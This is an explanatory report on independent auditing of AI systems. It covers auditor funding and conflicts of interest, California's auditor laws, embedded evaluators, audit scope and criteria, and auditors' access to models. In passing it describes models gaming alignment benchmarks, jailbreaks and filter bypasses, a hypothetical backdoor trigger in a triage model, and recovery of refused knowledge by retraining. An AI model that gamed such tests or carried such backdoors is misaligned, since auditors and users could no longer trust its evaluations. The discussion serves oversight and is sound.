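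The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the company being audited choose and pay the auditor. Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund and an outside body uses it to appoint auditors, so an auditor who reports problems still gets work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better when it announced that it would pay Accenture directly. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates.

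Pollution control provides good evidence for the remedy, and more than anyone has produced for the alternatives. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their environmental auditors as usual. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the payment mattered on its own. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than repeating an assessment of a language model.

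Donations avoid the fee problem but can create a milder version of it. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026, and it refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. Disclosure helps readers take this dependence into account when they read a Transluce report on an Anthropic model, but it doesn't remove the dependence. If the Anthropic employees stopped giving, Transluce would have to replace nearly a third of its income.

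A company can shop for a lenient auditor without anyone being dishonest. The supermarket chain's impact ratio was 0.70, with 30% of men and 21% of women (210 of 1,000) reaching the cut-off. Suppose the chain asks three firms how they would do the audit. Two would count every applicant. The third would leave out people with long career breaks because they are "not comparable". Assume this removes no men and 200 women, 10 of whom had reached the cut-off. The women's rate rises to 25% (200 of 800) and the ratio to 0.83. The program now passes, the chain hires the third firm, and the other two learn that lenient methods win contracts.

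Anthropic has proposed a rating and assignment system for evaluators to prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment would stop the chain from picking the third firm. Ratings would help only if the raters can recognise a lenient audit, which requires someone to redo a sample of audits from the original data, as the second team did in Gujarat. A cheaper precaution is to set the counting rules before anyone asks for price quotes.

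An individual auditor may also hope to work for the company being audited, and so have little incentive to report findings that would embarrass it. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which the auditor may not join the company. An early draft of California's law on auditors, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), banned such moves for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature removed the ban. Long bans have a drawback in a small field, because people who might want to work at a developer later could decide never to audit one.

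Social closeness is harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Evaluators can keep people with such ties off the relevant work. Transluce requires its staff to report potential conflicts, and it bars anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it from evaluating that developer. But friendships are so common in this field that a strict rule might leave few people to do evaluations.

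All these remedies need somebody to enforce them. American accountants have had an outside inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, since the Enron scandal. Manheim and colleagues want standards boards to supervise AI auditors. For now, the closest equivalent for frontier evaluators is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators who adopt it to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

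### Rules for auditors in California, Virginia and ISO/IEC 42006

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register at California's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The early draft covered only audits that a statute required, which would have been very few in California. The final wording appears to include a voluntary audit of whether a developer has followed its safety framework under SB 53. A newspaper that tests Harrow's program with fake applications probably doesn't have to register, because it isn't examining internal controls or working on anyone else's behalf.

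Registered auditors must follow these rules, among others:

- They may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one.
- They may not audit a system, process or control that they materially designed, built or ran for the auditee.
- Nobody may work on an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it.
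- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit.
- The team as a whole must have the knowledge and skills that the audit requires.

The fourth rule would let an auditor accept a job from the company right after finishing the audit. The law also requires the auditor's report to state what the auditor did not assess and where access or evidence fell short. These disclosures would help anyone who read the report, but it goes to the auditee, and the law does not require the auditee to publish it.

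Registration is little evidence of an auditor's quality. An auditor submits a description of its services, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, and the agency publishes them with a notice that the state does not endorse any auditor. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report them.

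The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence and the contents of reports if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This exemption is reasonable for conflicts of interest, where accountants' rules are stricter and older. It is more worrying for skill, because it also covers the rule about the team's knowledge. An accounting firm then has to understand model training only as far as the general duty of competence in its professional code requires.

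The second law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), goes further than a register by requiring the same agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant has sufficient technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also work out how to suspend an IVO, for instance over misrepresentation or lapses in cybersecurity.

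No company has to hire an IVO, but SB 813 offers a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive. A developer that expects to be sued might therefore decide that an audit is worth the fee.

Under the enacted law, the agency convenes working groups on standards and criteria. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help write the criteria for the organisations that assess them. Summaries of the bill are easy to get wrong because an earlier draft, which the California Assembly analysed, was very different. It would instead have created a new state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for more ambitious safety.

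OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, as MLex (2026) reports, while the software industry group BSA complained that California was creating its own regime instead of building on national and international standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. Illinois's audit duty begins on the day of California's deadline for the IVO criteria and a year before the register becomes compulsory, so the first auditors of frontier developers may start work before either scheme affects them.

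Virginia considered something similar but enacted only a study, with no rules for auditors. As introduced, HB 797 would have let IVOs apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study the feasibility and cost of such a framework and report by 1 November 2026. If the commission favours the idea, it must also look at licensing.

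The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is already in use for a narrower purpose. It covers bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what the auditors must know, to the general rules for certification bodies. Those general rules forbid a body from selling a client advice on its management system and then certifying that system. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers. So the certifier who visits Harrow has an overseer, which few other AI auditors have. But the certificate covers Harrow's management of its AI, and a competent certifier could issue one without calculating how many women the program rejects.

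### The proposal to embed evaluators in companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Outsiders would need a way to tell whether a company was doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The essay cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

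Anthropic immediately adopted the idea on its own. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that the evaluators were to have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. By October, six METR employees had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, Accenture and SecureBio, which is, like METR, a non-profit. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

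Embedding an evaluator is attractive because they can watch decisions as people make them. For example, a visiting auditor might read that a developer delayed a training run for safety reasons, while an embedded evaluator could ask the engineers that week whether the reason was safety or a late delivery of chips.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of what is needed "extremely naive". Interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact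 sensitive material. Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial and political motives to decide what is redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers an early test. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

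Another point from the same interview partly answers Chiodo's objection. Chiodo argues that auditors with a million documents are as stuck as auditors with none, and that they most need access to people, which embedding provides. The difficulty is letting evaluators talk to staff without becoming their friends, and there are ways to try. American bank regulators rotate their senior examiners between banks, and AI evaluators could rotate between developers in the same way. Alternatively, the embedded team could gather the evidence while colleagues who have never met the staff write the conclusions. Using several evaluators also helps a little, since a company would have to win over all of them.

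None of this answers Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from the law. Even legal powers don't guarantee that supervisors will be tough. In 2009 an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. But an evaluator who could lose access altogether has an additional reason to be deferential. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. That could answer the objection if the law also stopped companies from choosing or dismissing the evaluators.

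### The shortage of qualified people

Chiodo argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. By that measure, six people at Anthropic cannot cover much, because a frontier developer has separate specialists for preparing training data, running reinforcement learning, securing weights, testing for biological risks and many other jobs. The developer can also usually pay these specialists more than a non-profit can.

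Sensible conflict-of-interest rules shrink the supply of auditors further by excluding some of the most capable candidates. The people who best understand a developer's training methods have usually worked there, and many still own shares. Under California's 12-month rule, an engineer who left a developer in June could not audit their former area of work until the following June. If they still owned shares, Anthropic's ban on equity would also exclude them until they sold.

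The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend between them should train some new evaluators, but training works only where somebody knows what to teach. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the talk of verifying and auditing is "putting the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game such tests. Methods for bias audits are better established. A statistician with a few months' training could check the supermarket chain's impact ratio, and another statistician could check that work. A certificate of competence in frontier safety auditing would at present mostly show that its holder is familiar with methods that experts still dispute.

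### Private or government auditors

Under California's IVO scheme, private organisations assess the models and the state assesses the organisations. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, welcomed Virginia's study as the first state law to advance it (Fathom's press release (2026) gives the votes as 84 to 14 and 40 to 0). Private assessors can pay salaries closer to those at developers, specialise in a single kind of risk and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. The state needs fewer experts because it judges perhaps a dozen organisations rather than every new model.

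Critics answer that private organisations need clients. If a developer can choose among a dozen IVOs, they may compete by being quick and agreeable, and the state's designation would then give them credibility they hadn't earned. To catch this, the agency would need people who can tell a good assessment from a bad one, but such people are scarce and the agency had hoped to do without them. It would also need a budget. The agency put its costs under a 2025 draft of AB 1405 at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), while METR alone raised at least seven times as much in six months.

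Government auditors would not have to please clients, and a law could let them demand documents or stop a release. But governments may struggle to match industry pay, and political pressure could influence the audits. Governments can also be as secretive as companies. MLex reports that the Trump administration was criticized for keeping private the details of a voluntary assessment scheme it had promised in June. OpenAI takes a middle position, wanting federal law to require technical assessments and set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require third-party audits and override some state rules on them, but it had not advanced by September.

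The case for private auditors is strongest where the criteria are clear and others can easily repeat the work, as with Harrow's selection rates, because any competitor with the same data could expose a lenient firm. For the dangers that worry Amodei, the evidence is secret, the methods are disputed and a mistake could harm people who never had a contract with anyone involved. The case for private auditors is weakest there, and a public body with legal powers seems the better choice in principle, if it could hire the staff.

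## Deciding what to examine and against which criteria

Once a client has hired an auditor, they have to agree on the audit's scope, meaning what the auditor will and won't examine, and on the criteria for judging the evidence. These decisions can settle the result before anyone runs a test. The firm that proposed to leave out applicants with long career breaks, for example, would have turned the supermarket chain's fail into a pass. Most scope decisions are more innocent, since an auditor with six weeks and a fixed budget has to leave things out. Problems usually arise when readers assume that the conclusion covers what the auditor left out.

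### Three audits of a hospital triage assistant

A precise claim is a helpful starting point for an audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) discusses claims about robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A testable claim identifies the system or component, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. "The triage assistant is reliable" is too vague to test. A precise enough replacement would be "When nurses' notes contain spelling mistakes, the assistant still gives the same urgency rating for at least 95% of patients", though an assistant that was consistently wrong would pass.

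Suppose a hospital builds such an assistant on a language model that it rents from a supplier (the example and its figures are invented). A nurse in the emergency department types notes about each new patient. The hospital's software adds the patient's records and sends everything to the model, which proposes an urgency rating from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The nurse accepts the rating or changes it. The arrangement has four faults that nobody has noticed, and whether an auditor finds them depends on the boundary:

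| Fault | Model-only audit | Whole-system audit | Supplier-to-user audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model underrates heart attacks in women | finds it | probably misses it | finds it if the budget allows separate model tests |
| The hospital's software cuts off long notes | misses it | finds it | finds it |
| Nurses stop checking the ratings at night | misses it | finds it | finds it |
| The supplier uses a smaller model on busy evenings | misses it | misses it | finds it if the supplier shares its logs |

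An auditor who examines only the model might write 50 descriptions of heart attacks, make a male and a female version of each, and submit them to the model. Suppose the model gives the top rating to 47 of the men and 38 of the women. This would be a serious finding, and the auditor could reach it without visiting the hospital, but it would not show how the staff use the ratings.

An auditor of the whole system would replay 400 real visits through the hospital's software and compare the results with ratings from senior nurses. The software cuts notes off after 2,000 characters. This affected 20 of the visits, and in 8 of them the missing text would have raised the urgency rating. The auditor would also find in the hospital's logs that nurses change 12% of the proposed ratings by day but only 3% at night, which suggests that the night shift has largely stopped checking them. But only two of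 the 400 patients were women having heart attacks, so this audit would probably miss the model's weakness, even though its scope is wider than that of an audit of the model alone.

The hospital's logs don't record which model answered. An auditor who follows the chain from supplier to patient could ask for the supplier's logs, which show that on busy evenings 30% of the hospital's requests go to a smaller, cheaper model. The whole-system auditor replayed the visits on a Tuesday morning and got the larger model every time. The supplier's contract also matters, because it may let the supplier replace the model or withdraw it without warning. Davis and colleagues cite the Argentine financial start-up Belo, which unexpectedly lost access to Anthropic's Claude. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google form.

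Supplier-to-user audits are also the hardest to carry out. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each company usually sees only part of the chain, and that the parts are hard to separate once combined. If the assistant misjudges a patient, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the cause was the supplier's training, the hospital's instructions to the model or an outdated entry in the patient's record.

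The supplier may also refuse to take part. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that the auditor then identify the outside components that could affect the conclusion and explain how the lack of access limits it. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but some practitioners pointed out that the list neglected suppliers, so the researchers added this advice as a 44th requirement. Nobody has yet tested whether following the list leads to better audits.

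### Mistaking a part for the whole

At frontier developers, the "abstraction error" of judging the whole by one part takes at least four forms, according to Brundage and colleagues.

An audit can mislead if it covers only the best-behaved system. A developer usually runs many models at once, including previews for partners, versions with different guardrails for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The public chatbot is the easiest to examine and probably the most carefully controlled. A favourable report on it could be accurate even if an internal agent with access to the company's code has hardly any controls.

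Another mistake is to overlook a changed configuration. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, filters and tools as well as its weights. If an auditor tests a model in March with web access switched off and the company switches it on in April, the March result may no longer apply. The auditor might also have tested a copy that never matched the version customers use.

Safe components can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a program that reads a user's email and another that pays bills might each be harmless alone, but together they could let a stranger trigger a payment by sending an email. Conversely, strong controls can keep risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. In a comparison with aviation, Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to failures of integration. Boeing had updated the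 control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors.

The last error concerns security. A developer may protect its public service well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

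Brundage and colleagues propose a whole-company audit, which covers computing hardware as well as models, systems and governance. Hardware is included because chips that the company cannot account for might be running a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Such an audit needs far more access and expertise than a test of one chatbot, and they accept that it is hard to achieve.

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake of studying the controls and neglecting the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that an audit of the systems around a model can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Such an audit also can't show whether the company should have released the model.

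### How researchers have approached wider audits

In August 2026 Davis and colleagues published the most detailed review so far of audits that look beyond the model. They collected 4,259 documents, 4,182 of them from six academic databases and the rest from their own files. They kept the 58 that both dealt with auditing and examined how the parts of an AI system connect with each other or with their surroundings. Most of these (65.5%) proposed audit methods. Health care was the most common subject, at 34.5%, followed by hiring at 12.1%.

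The review identifies three kinds of connection, and the triage assistant has a fault at each. The first is between components of a single system, such as the hospital's software passing notes to the model. The second is between a system and its surroundings, such as nurses deciding whether to trust a rating. The third is between one AI system and another, which in the 58 documents typically meant building a general-purpose model into a specialised product. Audits of the third kind were the weakest. They usually examined the supplier's model or the customer's product separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace problems from one to the other.

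The documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, about seven each on average, although one listed 18. Technical performance appeared in 69.0% of them and transparency in 56.9%. Only three qualities were specific to the joins:

- **Compatibility** (10.3%) is whether the connected parts work together, for example by using matching software versions.
- **Completeness** (8.6%) is whether a process has everything it needs. A check for it could catch the hospital's cut-off notes, but only five of the 58 documents included one.
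- **Oversight** (6.9%) is whether somebody clearly has the authority to make or overrule decisions.

Some researchers measured a model and described the result as an audit of a system. In the review's example, an audit of melanoma-detection systems reported only model-level figures, such as sensitivity (the share of real melanomas that the model detects). A hospital would also need to know what doctors do with those detections.

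It was often unclear who the auditor was. Only 44.8% of the documents used the word "auditor", mostly without explaining the person's position or qualifications. The reviewers counted at least ten roles in the audits, including developers, domain experts, end-users and outside vendors, and 65.5% of the documents divided the work among several of them. Dividing the work can bring in useful knowledge. In one audit of radiology software, a radiologist and a data scientist spent hours together reading every case that the AI got wrong. But developers who take part are judging their own system, and with several people involved it may be hard to tell who is responsible for the conclusion.

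Davis and colleagues also sorted the audits' outputs by what they were for:

| Function | Typical output | For the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk exploration | question lists, comparisons with human experts | asking nurses where the assistant might mislead them |
| Risk determination | measurements, pass-or-fail results | counting how often it rates patients too low |
| Coordination | task lists, requirements | deciding who collects the supplier's logs |
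| Procedural regularity | standard reports, certificates | letting another auditor repeat the work next year |

Risk determination was the most common, with 53.4% of the documents producing measurements. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification scheme. Two auditors could therefore examine the same hospital, reach opposite conclusions and have no shared rule for resolving the disagreement.

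Aviation expects an audit to have an independent auditor, a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. The reviewers compared the 58 documents with these expectations, and most met only the last. This is weak evidence that such tests are common, because the reviewers had selected documents that looked beyond the model.

These figures describe research papers and may not apply to working auditors. The reviewers searched in November 2024, mainly in academic databases and only for documents in English, so they probably missed many audits by companies and community groups. They also missed nearly all of the recent work on frontier developers. They left out the texts of international standards, partly because they couldn't access them. They did not judge whether the audits achieved their aims.

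Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use a wide scope in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They examine a system from the first idea to monitoring after release, interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and score both the process and its results against a list of good practices. They call this assurance because they associate "audit" with checking for violations afterwards. They tried the method on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own method, and they assumed, without showing, that a good process produces good outcomes.

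### Where the criteria come from

An auditor can take criteria from the law, a technical standard, the auditee's own policy or its public claims. For the triage assistant, the options might look like this:

| Source | Possible criterion | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Law | accuracy "appropriate" for a high-risk system | how many wrong ratings are acceptable |
| Technical standard | a documented procedure for dealing with faults | whether the ratings are right |
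| The hospital's policy | a nurse reviews every rating | whether the nurse has time to think about it |
| A public claim | "as accurate as an experienced nurse" | everything the hospital didn't claim |

Legal criteria have the advantage that the auditee can't choose them, but they are often vague. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but someone still has to set the numerical thresholds. Laws also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues compared sources of criteria for frontier developers and found that the California and New York laws do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor who followed only those laws could give a clean report to a company whose product causes such harms.

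Technical standards are usually more specific, but some of the best known, such as ISO/IEC 42001, deal mainly with how organizations manage AI. Company policies and public claims are easier to check, but an organization can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. For example, a hospital that promises nothing about accuracy cannot fail this kind of audit for inaccuracy.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine these sources and to be free to set their own measures and criteria. This would stop a company from choosing the standards it is judged by. It would also let auditors choose unusually strict or lenient measures, so they should explain their choices in the audit report.

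The dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, shows how much an audit's result can depend on the criterion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that ProPublica found the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

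A program's risk labels can be calibrated and still produce false alarms at a higher rate in one group than in another. Suppose a program labels 60 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 people in group B as high-risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high-risk reoffend and 10% of the others do, so the labels are calibrated. Group A then contains 60 people who never reoffend, of whom 24 (40%) were labeled high-risk. Group B contains 80 such people, of whom 8 (10%) were labeled high-risk. An auditor who tests for calibration would pass the program, and one who compares false alarms would fail it. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both criteria, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more for people awaiting a court's decision, and the auditor should not make that decision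 alone.

Fairness has explicit criteria, though they are disputed. By contrast, Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much work on AI safety still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. They suggest borrowing from fields such as environmental and financial law, which have developed measurable rules for particular uses. For the triage assistant, this might mean a limit on how many heart attacks it may rate below 2. A limit for a general-purpose model would be much harder to write, because the same answer about a chemical could help a student or a poisoner.

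### What the pymetrics auditors left out

The audit of pymetrics, the hiring company whose auditors examined its code, shows why an auditor has to state the exclusions. The company screened job applicants with twelve short computer games. Typically, 50 to 100 of a client's best employees played them, and a model then looked for applicants who played in a similar way. The company claimed that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule. Researchers from Northeastern University tested that claim in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, report their five questions and the answers:

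- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- Did the models use sex or race as an input? They did not.
- Could a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying bad data? The auditors tried to do this and failed.
- Could an employee release a biased model, by accident or on purpose? The software didn't prevent it, but a second data scientist had to review each model and a checklist of more than 100 questions. The auditors thought this reasonable.
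- Could the way the company prepared its data distort the test? The company filled gaps in players' results with median values, and some groups had more gaps than others. Other ways of filling them made no substantial difference.

The auditors said that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions and limitations. Kun notes that the company's staff briefed them and supplied information but took no direct part in the judgement. Staff did have a say in the scope, as both sides agreed beforehand that the auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule. The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure anything useful for a job, because as computer scientists they felt unqualified to judge that. Selecting candidates by lottery would also tend to satisfy the rule, so the pass is no evidence that the games pick good employees.

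The auditors also left out combinations of groups, such as Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the program selects 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. It has selected 45% of men and 40% of women, and also 45% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Both impact ratios are 0.89, so the program passes comfortably. But it selected only 30% of Black women, compared with 50% of the most-selected groups, which is a ratio of 0.60. Wilson and colleagues explain that pymetrics was interested in such combinations but regulators didn't recognise them. Choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have exposed the company to legal disputes.

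One less obvious exclusion was a procedure that the auditors themselves relied on. They couldn't confirm that the people in the company's test data resembled real applicants. They took some comfort from the company's annual check of models already in use, which should catch any that turn out to be unfair, but that check was outside the audit and they hadn't examined it.

The auditors also assumed that pymetrics had given them representative material, although they watched a live demonstration to confirm that the code matched. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* says auditors should not generally assume good faith, but it judges this audit much more thorough than HireVue's.

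Readers can weigh these limits because the auditors published them. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues put the main exclusions in the executive summary of *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* and also released their contract and budget. HireVue's auditor had looked at only one assessment and, according to Brookings, noted that that assessment did not represent the company's models or cover the types most likely to be biased. But because the report was under a non-disclosure agreement, an employer who read only HireVue's press release had no easy way to find out how little the auditor had examined.

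## Getting access to systems, records and people

An auditor may not be able to examine everything in the agreed scope. Following the hospital's triage assistant from supplier to patient, for example, is possible only if the supplier hands over its logs, which it may have no duty to do. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier developers share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Auditors without a contract have to rely on what is publicly available, what users give them and, in a few cases, what a law lets them demand.

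### What each kind of access allows

For the triage assistant, the options look like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | submit notes and compare the ratings | that a fault exists, and how often it occurs in the notes tried | the cause, and faults that those notes don't trigger |
| Grey-box | also see some internal values, such as the probability of each rating | how close the model came to a different rating | most of the reasoning behind it |
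| White-box | also search the model for weaknesses and retrain it | what the model does under much harsher tests | proof that no fault remains, and how nurses use the ratings |
| Documents | read training records, test results and logs | whether the company followed its own procedures | how the finished model treats a new patient |
| Staff | ask for reasons and watch people work | why the company made its choices | whatever staff don't know or won't admit |

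Grey-box access helps most when the model's decision is close. Suppose the assistant rates a woman with chest pain 2 instead of 1. An auditor with black-box access sees only the 2, but one who can also see the probabilities might find that the model gave 51% to a 2 and 48% to a 1, so a slightly different note could have changed the result. To learn this from the ratings alone, the auditor might have to submit the same note hundreds of times.

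With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small change to a note would move the rating most, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge often remains, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a few new training examples made it accessible again. Retraining a copy therefore gives an idea of what a thief could get out of a stolen model.

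### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues first point out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction. Testers choose the inputs they think matter and miss faults they didn't imagine. One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. If someone had tampered with the triage model so that it rated every patient from one postcode as a 5, an auditor could submit thousands of notes without using that postcode and so miss the backdoor.

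A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. If it was the filter, an attacker who gets around it would get the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain its answer is little help, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.

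Casper and colleagues' best example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might suspect that a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different answers. With black-box access, the auditor can compare many pairs of conversations, but finding no difference proves little about untested conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's internal activity. If a separate program trained to look for this information can't find it, the model is probably not using it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

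Their evidence is about individual techniques. They did not compare two complete audits of the same system with different access, so their paper doesn't show how many more faults a white-box audit would find. Some of the evidence also favours black-box auditors. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using full access to an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed ones. A black-box auditor can do the same, though the attacks may fail on models that differ too much from the open one.

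### Cen and Alur on evidence and the burden of proof

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have and agree that some audits need more. They mainly oppose the idea that a company could hand over its data or code without ever letting the auditor query the finished model.

A company could give an auditor the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its design without the weights) or the trained model. Only the trained model gives firm evidence of how the system behaves, because two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness depending on many other choices. The other materials can still expose bad decisions. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The public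 learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about it years earlier.

An auditor can also reuse black-box tests after the developer redesigns the model, run them on competing products and use them to try situations that haven't happened yet, without learning many trade secrets.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access an auditor needs. The auditor starts with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. For the supermarket chain and the four-fifths rule, let *R* be the program's true impact ratio, the ratio it would show over an endless supply of similar applicants. The auditor can presume compliance (*R* ≥ 0.8) or non-compliance (*R* < 0.8).

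In the chain's records, 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women reached the cut-off, a ratio of 0.70. If *R* were exactly 0.8, chance would produce a ratio that low only about 4% of the time. An auditor who presumes compliance and tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore report a violation. If the chain instead handed over only a tenth of its records, showing 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would produce a ratio that low about 29% of the time. The auditor then couldn't report a violation, so the chain would gain by withholding evidence.

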